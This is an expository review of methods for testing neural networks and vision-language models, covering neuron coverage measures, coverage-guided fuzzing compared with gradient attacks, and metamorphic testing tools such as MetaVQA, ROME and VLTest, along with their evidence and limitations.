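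To score a whole set of tests, Kim and colleagues divide the surprise scale from zero to an upper limit into equal buckets and count the share that contain at least one input. The limit excludes inputs too surprising to be useful, such as a traffic sign given to a network that classifies animals. In their view, a good set ranges from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones.

"Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy" tested whether surprise could separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. For each attack, the researchers trained a simple detector on 1,000 images of each kind and tested it on 9,000 more of each. Its best ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random ordinary one, was 100% for handwritten digits and 94.53% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In another experiment, retraining on adversarial images chosen to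 cover a wide range of surprise improved accuracy against such images by up to 77.5%. Both results concern deliberate attacks, so they provide little evidence about the ordinary mutations a fuzzer makes.

Measuring surprise also takes a lot of computation. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) explain in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* that the number of distance calculations grows with the size of the test set multiplied by the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, comparing every pair takes 500 million calculations. Their faster implementation cut the running time by up to 97%.

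### How activations vary together

The neurons in a layer often rise and fall together, which a separate count for each neuron can't capture. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed NLC (short for "neural coverage"), which measures both how much each neuron's output varies and how the outputs vary together. For neurons i and j, it uses the covariance

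cov(i, j) = average of (output of i − mean of i) × (output of j − mean of j)

This is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and equal to the ordinary variance if i and j are the same neuron. For a layer with m neurons,

layer score = (1 / m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons

and NLC is the sum of the layer scores. There is no threshold to choose.

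In the four-neuron example, inputs A and B differ only in neuron 2, so the layer score is 0.0025 / 16 = 0.00016. Adding C gives variances of 0.142 for neuron 1 and 0.037 for neuron 2, and a covariance of −0.071, which counts twice. This raises the score to 0.322 / 16 = 0.020, nearly 130 times higher. NLC therefore registers both B and C as new, but gives C far more weight.

Yuan and colleagues first tested whether the measures increase with the diversity of images or just with their number. They made 10,000 near-copies of 100 CIFAR-10 images by adding faint noise. On ResNet-50, the near-copies raised k-multisection coverage by 27.0 percentage points over the training data, while 10,000 different test images raised it by only 8.5 points. NLC correctly scored the different images higher, at 1.03 compared with 0.05 for the near-copies.

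They then used each measure to guide a fuzzer that rotated, blurred, restyled or otherwise changed 1,000 seed images. The table gives the number of the fuzzer's saved images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Guide | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
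| Boundary coverage | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| TensorFuzz's distance | 37 of 52 | 7,902 of 10,000 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 73 of 93 | 7,246 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

NLC did best on both datasets, and its images scored best on two standard measures of how natural they looked. But the comparison with random mutation is uneven. A guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutations of a seed before saving one, while the random fuzzer saved its first attempt, so the table compares saved images rather than equal numbers of tries. The random fuzzer also skipped the check on how far an image had changed, which may have raised its error count.

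Using TensorFuzz's distance, the researchers saved 52 images on one dataset and 10,000 on the other. They had to choose a separate distance limit for each dataset, so those choices may explain part of the gap. NLC doesn't require this choice, but its score has no natural maximum and quadruples when every activation doubles. A tester can use NLC to compare two test sets on one network, but not to say that a network is 80% tested.

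In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) try to define a closer equivalent of a path through a program. They start with the score for the network's chosen class and work backwards, dividing the score among the neurons in each layer according to their contribution. The largest contributors in each layer form a path. They group similar paths from the training data, then measure how far a new input's path departs from its group. One version of this measure compares which neurons are on the path, and the other compares their activations.

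Masking the neurons on these paths changed 98.9% of predictions on average. This is good evidence that those neurons matter to the answer, but it doesn't establish that each path is a separate rule, the way a path through a program is.

### What would have to change for a VLM

None of these studies, which date from 2017 to 2022, tested a VLM. Most used image classifiers that take a picture of fixed size and choose from a fixed list of classes. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the phone photograph becomes 2,852 patches, and each of the encoder's 27 layers outputs 1,152 numbers for every patch, so a tester has to decide what counts as a neuron before measuring coverage.

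One option is to treat each of the 1,152 positions in the vector as a neuron and call it active if it exceeds the threshold on any patch. This would make coverage far too easy to reach. If a neuron exceeds the threshold on one patch in a thousand, and the patches are independent, a single photograph activates it with a probability of

1 − 0.999^2,852 = 94%

Averaging over the patches, by contrast, can hide a misread digit, because the digit may occupy only one or two patches and barely change the average.

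Keeping every patch separate preserves the detail but makes images of different sizes hard to compare. The photograph has 2,852 patches at a height of 1,007 pixels and 2,944 at 1,008. TensorFuzz can't subtract one list of activations from the other, because they have different lengths. Even at equal sizes, moving the picture sideways by one patch would change nearly every entry in the list but little of the content.

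The threshold for counting a neuron as active is also a problem. In many older networks, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so "active" has a clear meaning. Transformers, the type of network used in most VLMs, often use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero. Measures that use continuous values, such as NLC and TensorFuzz's distance, suit transformers better.

None of these measures was designed to record attention, the mechanism by which each patch takes in information from the others. For 2,852 patches, one attention head (one of several that work in parallel in each layer) computes about 8.1 million weights. These weights could matter more than the activations for some failures. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-NeXT could often read the relevant text but relied on it less when answering under one of the two layouts. A measure confined to the vision encoder would miss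 this, because the encoder in such models processes the picture without the question as input, so a photograph would get the same score whatever the user asked.

Several of these methods need class labels, which generated text doesn't have. DeepXplore's objective uses the probability of a class, and distance-based surprise compares inputs within and between classes. A VLM may answer "4", "four" or "There are four apples", so a tester would first have to group equivalent answers into classes. The language model also produces new activations for each word it writes, so longer answers would tend to score higher on any measure that counts them all. NLC and TensorFuzz's distance don't need classes, and their designers also tried them on networks that generate images or text.

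Storage may be the most immediate obstacle. The outputs of the encoder's 27 layers come to 88.7 million numbers for the phone photograph, or 177 megabytes at two bytes each. Ten thousand such images would take nearly 1.8 terabytes, not counting attention weights or anything in the language model. NLC doesn't have to keep past activations, but its table of covariances grows with the square of the number of neurons. If each of the 1,152 positions counts as one neuron, the table for one layer has 1.3 million entries. If each patch has its own neurons, the table has 10.8 trillion entries and would fill 43 terabytes.

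Computing time also rules out some of the measures. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-50, Yuan and colleagues needed 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage, 4.4 for NLC, 75.9 for TensorFuzz's distance and 432.5 for distance-based surprise. Distance-based surprise took more than 12 hours for a single ImageNet test set. DeepGauge's ranges and both kinds of surprise also need the training data, which VLM developers seldom release in full. All of these measures require access to the network's internal values, so an outside tester can't apply them to a closed model.

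## Whether neuron coverage finds failures

Neuron coverage is worth measuring only if it helps testers find failures. Of two test sets with the same number of images, the one with higher coverage might expose more failures. A search that keeps images that raise coverage might also find failures faster than one that ignores coverage.

Testing either claim requires controls. Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and expose more failures, so if size varies, coverage and failures will appear linked even if coverage itself is useless. A comparison of search methods has to give each one the same time or number of attempts.

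### The standard set by code coverage

Code coverage is an imperfect predictor of how many bugs a test suite finds, even in ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate.

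Code coverage is a better guide for fuzzers. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the bugs it found. But the fuzzer with the highest coverage did not always find the most bugs.

Code coverage also has a logical basis that neuron coverage lacks. A test can't reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs, so an uncovered line is a gap in the testing. But as Yuan and colleagues point out, a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect a network's answer. An "uncovered" neuron takes part in the calculation for every test image, so only experiments can show whether activating it more strongly would expose new failures.

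### Full coverage from a few inputs

Neuron coverage can guide a fuzzer only while there is coverage left to gain. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cites experiments by Sun, Huang and Kroening in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons. Sekhon's own tests, which counted a neuron as active if its output was above zero, reached 100% coverage of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with two inputs. Further testing found many more failures. A fuzzer that kept only inputs that raised neuron coverage would have stopped adding to its corpus after the second input.

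The network and the threshold affect how quickly coverage rises. In Sekhon's tests, ten random inputs covered an average of only 30.5% of the neurons across three LeNet networks. Yuan and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 training images alone could cover every neuron in a ResNet at a threshold of 0.2. Raising the threshold leaves more neurons to cover, but the tester has no obvious way to know which threshold, if any, separates tested from untested behaviour.

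Full code coverage doesn't guarantee correct software either. But reaching every branch of a large program usually takes many varied tests, so trying to reach them all tends to give the test set a breadth that two pictures of digits can't provide.

### Coverage, robustness and faults

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a link between coverage and robustness across 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the successful attack images from a different method. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

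For each network, they measured coverage on the standard test images and robustness, which is how well the network's answers withstand small changes to an image. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change that could alter an answer. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

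A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one reverses the other. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is less robust in 64.5% of pairs. Among the other coverage measures, only strong activation coverage correlated positively with the CLEVER score, and the correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

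This is indirect evidence about test sets, because every network for a given dataset was tested on the same images, so coverage varied only with the network. The retraining results are more relevant. Dong and colleagues compared the coverage that the attack images added with the robustness that the network gained from retraining. They found no significant correlation except on CIFAR-10, where larger gains in top-k coverage went with smaller gains in the CLEVER score.

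They suggest that the comparison with software doesn't hold because retraining can change the whole network, whereas a programmer can correct one faulty line and leave the rest alone. A test set could therefore expose many failures without leading to a more robust network.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, examined failures directly, using natural images rather than attack images. They grouped failures with similar image features and similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault, because many misclassified images fail for the same reason. Across four datasets and five networks, coverage did not correlate with the number of faults or with the diversity of the images.

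Their choice of natural images matters because adversarial images can make coverage look more useful than it is. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which coverage correlated with the number of misclassified images only when the test set included adversarial images. These images often push neuron activations outside their usual range, so they can raise coverage for reasons unrelated to errors in normal use.

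Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more success with geometric diversity, which measures how different the images in a set are from each other. They run each image through VGG-16, an older network trained on photographs, and collect its features as a row of numbers in a matrix V. Then

geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

where det is the determinant. For two images with only two features each, this is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two rows form. Features of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a diversity of 1. Features of (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are nearly alike, give only 0.01.

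Geometric diversity correlated with the number of faults and took less time to compute than coverage. Testers can compute it without running the network under test, so they could use it to choose images for a closed VLM. But VGG-16 may produce almost the same features for two scanned forms that differ in one digit, even if that digit changes the correct answer. The score also doesn't account for the question, which can determine whether a small detail matters.

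### Coverage against gradient search

A tester with access to a network's weights can search for failures more directly by calculating how each pixel affects the network's error. FGSM, the single-step attack from the DeepGauge experiment, changes an image x as follows:

new x = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to x)

Each pixel's value changes by ε in whichever direction should increase the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a small random change and takes several such steps, keeping the total change within a limit.

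*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that PGD, a gradient method, was better at finding failures than DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer from the previous section. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with a larger network, an added dataset of satellite images, and FGSM, a gradient method that needs less compute than PGD. Images from the gradient methods again caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter's (p < 0.001).

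The type of mutation doesn't seem to explain the gap. Yang and colleagues made one version of DeepHunter that could only change pixel values, for example by adjusting brightness or contrast, and another that could only move, stretch, rotate or blur the image. The two versions' misclassification rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.45).

Gradient search has an advantage over coverage-guided fuzzing because it calculates a useful direction in which to change each pixel, while coverage only helps a fuzzer decide whether to keep an image after a random mutation. Gradient search needs more access to the model than most coverage measures, which use only the neurons' outputs, but a tester who can read those outputs usually has an open model and can calculate gradients too.

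Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) that added a term to PGD to favour images with higher neuron coverage. The added term made PGD worse at finding adversarial images. DeepXplore's coverage term had a similar effect on handwritten digits.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether misclassified images that raise coverage are more useful for retraining than those that don't. They retrained networks on each kind separately, and none of the 11 measures of network quality differed significantly between the two sets of networks (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it gives testers no reason to prefer the images that raise coverage.

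The best evidence for DeepHunter in these experiments is that retraining on images from gradient attacks did not fix the failures DeepHunter had found, and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not fix the failures gradient search had found. Retraining on the gradient-attack images even lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). The mismatch remained when DeepHunter could only adjust pixel values, so rotation and blurring can't fully explain it. Both kinds of retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

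DeepHunter therefore finds failures that gradient search misses, but coverage guidance may not be the reason. All three versions of DeepHunter used it, and Yang and colleagues did not run the same mutations without it. Random changes to brightness, angle and sharpness might have found the same failures.

### Errors and harmless noise in transformers

The studies above used image classifiers that are small or old compared with the networks in a VLM. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested neuron coverage on transformers like those in most VLMs. Their models take only text, so the results don't directly cover image inputs. The main models were BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and LLaMA (7 billion). The tasks included classifying news and film reviews, comparing sentences, translating and summarising.

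Ren and colleagues counted each output of the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer's layers as a neuron. A transformer produces a separate set of these outputs for each token, so the team averaged each one over all the tokens in the text.

Their main experiment separates the effect of an error from the effect of changing the input. For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. From these they made 5,000 erroneous inputs, where a small change altered the model's answer, and 5,000 noisy inputs, where a similar change did not. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not affect its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

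If coverage responds to errors, erroneous inputs should raise it much more than noisy ones. The table shows the average increase in coverage for decoder-only transformers such as LLaMA. Causality-aware coverage, a newer measure, counts how many of the cause-and-effect links between neurons appear in the tests.

| Measure | Added by noisy inputs (percentage points) | Added by erroneous inputs (percentage points) |
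|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

One attack raised boundary coverage on LLaMA from 45.0% to 67.5%, but harmless misspellings raised it almost as much. A fuzzer guided by boundary coverage would therefore keep many inputs that the model handles correctly.

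Ren and colleagues conclude that, across all the measures and types of model, erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones. They give 0.28% elsewhere in their results, and the differences in their published table average about 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are tiny, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

The difference in coverage between erroneous and noisy inputs is probably not just chance. Erroneous inputs raised coverage significantly more in 16 of 33 combinations of measure and model type, although each test used only five repeated samples. Neuron coverage at the 0.75 threshold showed the clearest gap in decoder models, where erroneous inputs added more than twice as much as noisy ones. The gap was only 0.2 points in the other two model types.

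Averaging over tokens may have hidden some of the signal, as averaging over patches can for an image. A misspelling might strongly affect a few tokens but barely change the average for the whole text. A measure that kept the tokens separate might be more sensitive to errors, but also to harmless noise. Ren and colleagues left out the internal values from which transformers calculate attention, and suggest that future measures include them.

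Yuan and colleagues had earlier run a similar check on images. They used an attack to change 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without changing a ResNet's answers. The altered images raised boundary coverage by 3.33 percentage points over the training data, while the full set of 10,000 unaltered test images did not raise it. Here too, boundary coverage rose with unusual pixels that caused no errors.

### Diversity in transformers

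Coverage was much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues took a set of real texts and slightly altered a small sample of them to make two sets of near-copies, one as large as the real set and one larger. A measure passed if it scored the real texts highest, the larger set of near-copies second and the smaller set lowest.

The measures passed in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks. With translation and summarisation included, the tables show 44 passes out of 55, although the paper gives the total as 56. Most failures involved either low thresholds, where coverage was already close to 100%, or NLC and a variant of it.

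In another test, Ren and colleagues compared coverage from 2,500 texts in one category, 5,000 in the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases, so adding texts from a second category usually raised it more than adding the same number from the first. In BERT, for example, neuron coverage at the 0.75 threshold was 59.0%, 67.5% and 83.0%.

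These results seem to conflict with those of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found no correlation between coverage and diversity. The results may differ because their comparison was harder. Thousands of separate texts are far more varied than thousands of near-copies, so even a crude measure can distinguish the two sets. Two sets of natural images may differ in subtler ways.

### Guiding a fuzzer with coverage

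For their last experiment, Ren and colleagues built a text fuzzer that replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses and repeats words. Each run started from 1,000 seeds and generated 10,000 new texts. The guided versions kept a text for further mutation if it raised coverage. The table shows how many of the new texts changed a classifier's answer.

| Guide | Texts that changed the answer | Gain over random (percentage points) | Time |
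|---|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | – | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 | 265 seconds |

Combining all three measures to guide mutation found 29% more failures than random mutation, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's abstract also reports 4.56, but its introduction gives 3.35%. The gain would be useful if coverage caused it.

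Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures than random mutation. If each text were an independent trial, two runs of the same fuzzer would typically differ by about 50 failures, so this gain could easily be chance. The larger gains are harder to attribute to chance.

These results could still have another cause. Random mutation started from the original texts, while the guided fuzzer could mutate a text it had already changed. Several changes are more likely than one to alter an answer, but they are also more likely to alter the text's meaning, in which case the new answer may be correct. The combined guide kept a text if any of the three measures rose, which gave it more chances to build on earlier changes. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of mutated texts as the guided fuzzer but choose them at random.

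The comparison also gave each method the same number of texts rather than the same amount of time. Without a running time for random mutation, we can't tell which method found more failures per minute. The combined guide took much longer for translation and summarisation, at 7,702 seconds, or more than two hours. It lowered the models' BLEU scores, which measure how closely an output matches a reference text, by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random mutation.

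### Better measures and other uses

Supporters of coverage can argue that these studies mostly show the weaknesses of early measures. The main test of that argument is NLC, which tracks how neurons' outputs vary together. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, ordinary test images raised NLC by 1.0, while misclassified images from two attacks raised it by 2.4 and 22.9. Images that the same attacks changed without causing an error raised it by at most 0.20.

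The sets differed greatly in size, though, as the misclassified ones came from 50,000 training images and the correctly classified one had only 1,000. When Ren and colleagues used equal numbers of erroneous and noisy texts, NLC did not differ significantly between them in any type of model. It usually fell when they added either kind, because inputs similar to existing ones can reduce the overall variation.

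NLC's pass rate in Ren and colleagues' study understates how well it measured diversity. It passed in only one of five cases, but it gave the real texts by far the highest score in all five. In LLaMA's classification results, the real texts scored 0.180, the smaller set of near-copies 0.113 and the larger set 0.105. NLC failed there only because it ranked the smaller set above the larger one, which is a minor fault because extra copies of the same few texts add little diversity.

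NLC also has the strongest results as a guide for fuzzing images. The images it helped find on ImageNet led to wrong answers in 732 classes, compared with 595 for random mutation. The guided fuzzer had more attempts per saved image, so this comparison doesn't show how much better NLC is than random mutation, but NLC may still be a better guide than the older measures.

Ren and colleagues propose using coverage more modestly, to choose which test inputs to label when a team can label only some of its data. Their results on diversity make this plausible, but they did not test whether the chosen inputs would expose more failures than a random selection.

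Choosing images this way could save work for a VLM, because a person often has to check the correct answer for each image and question. But the tester would first have to run every candidate image through the model to measure its coverage. Measuring geometric diversity requires only a smaller network, and a tester who knows the document type, image size and kind of question can balance the test set on those without running a network. To justify the extra computation, coverage would have to find more failures than these methods for the same number of labels, and none of these studies has tested that on a VLM.

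## Deciding when a changed answer is a failure

A fuzzer also needs a way to tell a failure from a correct response to a changed input. The one-pixel resizes that Lin and colleagues used hardly raise this problem, because they don't change what the picture shows. Larger mutations may change the correct answer.

Suppose a photograph shows three dogs, and a model correctly accepts the statement "There are at least two dogs". If a mutation removes one dog, the statement is still true. If a mutation changes the statement to "There are more than two dogs", the new statement is true of the original photograph. But if the fuzzer makes both changes, the picture shows two dogs and the statement is false. The model would then be right to reject the statement, but a fuzzer that treats every changed answer as a failure would report a bug.

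Some testers still count a changed answer as a failure. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) tests a VLM that helps a robot find rubbish under water, and records a violation if a main label differs between the original picture and the altered one.

### Rules that connect several answers

Testing with metamorphic relations, which dates from 1998, can reveal a bug even when the correct output is unknown. For example, a program that gives different results for sin(x) and sin(π − x) has a bug. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one such relation can check any number of generated inputs.

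Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perception Matters*, applied the idea to visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about pictures. Their tool, MetaVQA, writes simple questions about objects in a photograph and checks relations like these:

| Change | How the answers should compare |
|---|---|
| Split "How many people and giraffes?" into two questions | The two counts add up to the total |
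| Swap "people" and "giraffes" | The count stays the same |
| Ask "Is there any giraffe?" and "Is there no giraffe?" | One answer is yes and the other is no |
| Cut the picture into strips without cutting through an object | The counts for the strips add up to the total |
| Insert or cover an object that the question doesn't mention | The answer stays the same |
| Cover one of the objects that the question counts | The count falls by one |

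The researchers found more than 4.9 million violations in ten models, all now old. The last relation proved essential. ViLBERT broke the rule about covering an unmentioned object in only 0.20% of tests, but it broke the rule about covering a counted object in 99.74% because it answered "0" to most counting questions. An answer of 0 stays the same when an unrelated object is covered, and it satisfies the splitting rule because 0 = 0 + 0, so a model can pass many consistency tests without using the picture.

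A relation can also be wrong. MetaVQA sometimes splits a count of people by what they are doing, such as walking and reading, and requires the group counts to add up to the total. Someone who reads while walking belongs in both groups but counts once in the total, so a model could answer all three questions correctly and still violate the relation.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ROME*, tested captioning systems, which describe a picture in a sentence. ROME erases objects from a photograph and fills the gaps with plausible background. The caption of the emptier picture shouldn't name any object that the caption of the fuller one leaves out:

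objects named after erasing ⊆ objects named before erasing

In one example, a photograph showed four vases in a stone window. After ROME erased one vase, the captioning system VinVL described the other three as "a group of balls".

ROME reported 10,242 suspicious pairs of captions across five systems, starting from 226 seeds. Two of the researchers checked the pairs and confirmed an error in 9,121, or 89%. Of the false alarms, 44% arose because the language software mistook singular for plural or the reverse, as with "sheep", and 8% because it matched the wrong synonyms. So more than half came from comparing the captions, not from editing the pictures. The rest came from badly filling the gaps left by erased objects (19%) and from erasing objects too small to need a mention (29%). The 89% depends on a strict standard that counts omissions as errors. About a third of the confirmed errors were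 omissions, such as a description of a table that doesn't mention the chairs.

*MetaRA* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases the question and then adjusts the whole picture slightly, edits one object, changes the style or background, or adds text. It relies on the original answer remaining correct. This is risky because its object edits include shifting the colour and covering part of the object, either of which could change the correct answer to a question about that object.

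For pictures with a lot of text, MetaRA replaces the object edits with a mirror flip. In one example, a model asked for the title of the book "Vermont Beautiful" answered "TNOMREV LUFITUAEB" after the flip, and MetaRA counted this as a failure. But the letters appear in that order in the mirrored picture, so the answer is a fair transcription of what the model received. The relation that includes the flip had an average failure rate of 11.3% on text-heavy tasks, which includes both misreadings of mirrored words and faithful copies of them.

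False alarms of this kind are common outside vision too. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 62% of 967 manually checked violations were real faults. The rest were false alarms, most often caused by faulty changes to the input. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from ordinary fuzzing, in which adding spaces to the end of a YAML file (a format often used for settings) can change the text a correct parser reads.

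### How VLTest makes and checks its inputs

In *VLTEST*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) check whether each mutation preserved the answer instead of assuming that it did. Their tool, VLTest, covers three tasks: deciding whether a caption matches a picture, deciding whether a statement is true of two pictures (only one of which it mutates), and answering a short question.

VLTest resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and passes it to VQGAN, a neural network that converts it into a 32 by 32 grid of codes. Each code comes from a fixed set of 8,192 and roughly represents a patch of colour and texture. A decoder can turn the grid back into a picture.

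To mutate the picture, VLTest replaces each of the 15 most frequent codes in the grid, everywhere it occurs, with another code. A rank sets the strength of the change, from 1 for the most similar code in the vocabulary to 8,191 for the least similar. VLTest tries the ranks in the order 1, 4,097, 2,049, 6,145 and so on, always filling in the largest gaps, so even a short run includes both faint and strong changes. It drops duplicates, including pictures that become identical after the model's preprocessing.

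To vary the text, VLTest uses a paraphrasing model to write five versions. A language model then suggests replacements for up to five words in each version, leaving names and numbers unchanged. VLTest keeps the results closest in meaning to the original.

Three filters then remove changes likely to alter the answer:

- The text filter requires the old and new texts to imply each other. The statements about dogs fail this test, because "more than two" implies "at least two" but not the reverse.
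- The image filter requires the new picture to resemble the old one, according to a separate vision model.
- The pair filter checks how well the text still fits the picture. A matching caption has to keep at least 95% of its original score, and the score of a mismatched caption may rise by no more than 0.05. VLTest can't use this filter for questions or false statements, where a good fit doesn't indicate the right answer.

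Before filtering, 78.8% of the text changes and 86.5% of the image changes preserved the answer. After filtering, the shares were 93.1% and 95.4%, respectively. The filters also discarded between 9% and 16% of the usable changes.

VLTest runs the model on the remaining inputs and keeps as candidate failures those whose output no longer matches a reference answer. Another VLM, Llama-4-Maverick, then judges each candidate in two separate calls. In the first, it receives the seed, the seed's correct answer and the mutated input, and decides whether that answer is still correct. This call leaves out the output of the model under test, so a fluent wrong answer can't influence the decision. The judge receives the output only in the second call, where it decides whether the output is right.

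| Is the seed's answer still correct? | Is the model's output right? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Confirmed failure |
| Yes | Yes, in different words | Not a failure |
| No | Not used | Not a failure |
| Input makes no sense, or the judge can't tell | Not used | Not counted |

Giving the judge the seed's answer makes its task easier, because it only has to decide whether an edit changed the number of dogs rather than count them from scratch.

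VLTest can find answers that change when they shouldn't, but its design misses every case where the model should have changed its answer and didn't. If a mutation removes a dog and the model still answers "three", the output matches the reference answer and never becomes a candidate. MetaVQA's rule about covering a counted object catches these errors, as does any test where the new answer is known because a program drew the scene.

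### Testing each change alone

When a model fails on an input whose picture and text have both changed, either change alone might have caused the failure. VLTest therefore tests four versions of each input, which it calls cells. In one case, the image edit shifted the shading of some donuts.

| | "What color are the donuts?" | "Which color do these donuts have?" |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed picture | Brown | Brown |
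| Edited picture | Brown | Yellow |

The model answered correctly when each change was made alone and failed only when they were combined. VLTest reports a case like this as an attributed joint failure if the judge finds that "brown" is still the correct answer in all three altered cells and that the model answered incorrectly only in the last.

The top row uses a reconstruction of the seed picture instead of the original file. Encoding a picture as VQGAN codes and decoding it again loses some detail, even if VLTest changes none of the codes. Reconstruction changed the correct answer for 2% to 6% of the seeds, which VLTest then rejected. For 4% to 9% of the remaining seeds, the models gave a different output after reconstruction. If the original file appeared in the top row, a tester could mistake the effect of reconstruction for the effect of the edit. Because every cell uses a reconstructed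 picture, the cells differ only in the deliberate changes.

VLTest also requires the model to answer the reconstructed seed correctly before testing begins. Depending on the model and task, 61% to 84% of the sampled seeds qualified.

### Effects that add up and effects that interact

In the donut case, each change might push the model part of the way towards "yellow", so that together they are enough to produce that answer. Or the two changes might have an effect together that neither has alone.

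Duan and colleagues separate these explanations using the probabilities the model gives to its answers. For each cell s, they compute a margin:

η(s) = log p(best reference answer) − log p(wrong answer)

The wrong answer is the one the model gave when both inputs changed. The margin is positive if the model prefers the right answer and negative if it prefers the wrong one. If the effects simply add up, the margin with both changes should be

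predicted η = η(image changed) + η(text changed) − η(seed)

The seed's margin comes off once because both of the other terms include it. Here are two invented cases:

| Cell | Effects add up | Effects interact |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Image changed | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Text changed | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Both changed, predicted | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Both changed, observed | −0.2 | −0.3 |

In both cases, the model starts with a margin of 2.0, meaning the right answer is about 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one (e² ≈ 7.4). In the first case, the image change alone lowers the margin by 1.2 and the text change alone lowers it by 1.1. These add up to 2.3, which is more than the starting margin, so addition explains the failure. In the second case, the changes lower the margin by only 0.4 and 0.5, which should leave 1.1. The model fails anyway, so the failure counts as an interaction.

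In the experiments, 16.5% of the joint failures were interactions and the rest were additive. The share of interactions ranged from 13.8% for PaliGemma on questions to 22.6% for ViLT on statements. The observed margin was typically about 0.12 higher than the prediction, so the two effects usually offset each other slightly. Most joint failures therefore come from two small losses of confidence and don't require a special weakness in how the model combines pictures with words. Testing one input at a time would miss these failures.

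### What the judge accepted and rejected

The main experiment used six combinations of model and task, with 100 seeds each. The four models, BLIP, ViLT, BEiT-3 and PaliGemma, are small and older than the Qwen models in earlier examples. VLTest produced 148,314 candidates, and the judge sorted them as follows:

| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failure | 121,235 | 81.7% |
| Correct answer had changed | 21,961 | 14.8% |
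| Invalid input, or judge abstained | 3,065 | 2.1% |
| Output correct in different words | 2,053 | 1.4% |

Even after filtering, a fuzzer without the judge would have reported about 22% more failures than the judge confirmed. In a smaller experiment with the filters off, the judge confirmed only 71.8% of candidates, so the overcount would have been 39%. Testers who compare fuzzers by the number of changed answers could therefore prefer the one that damages its inputs most.

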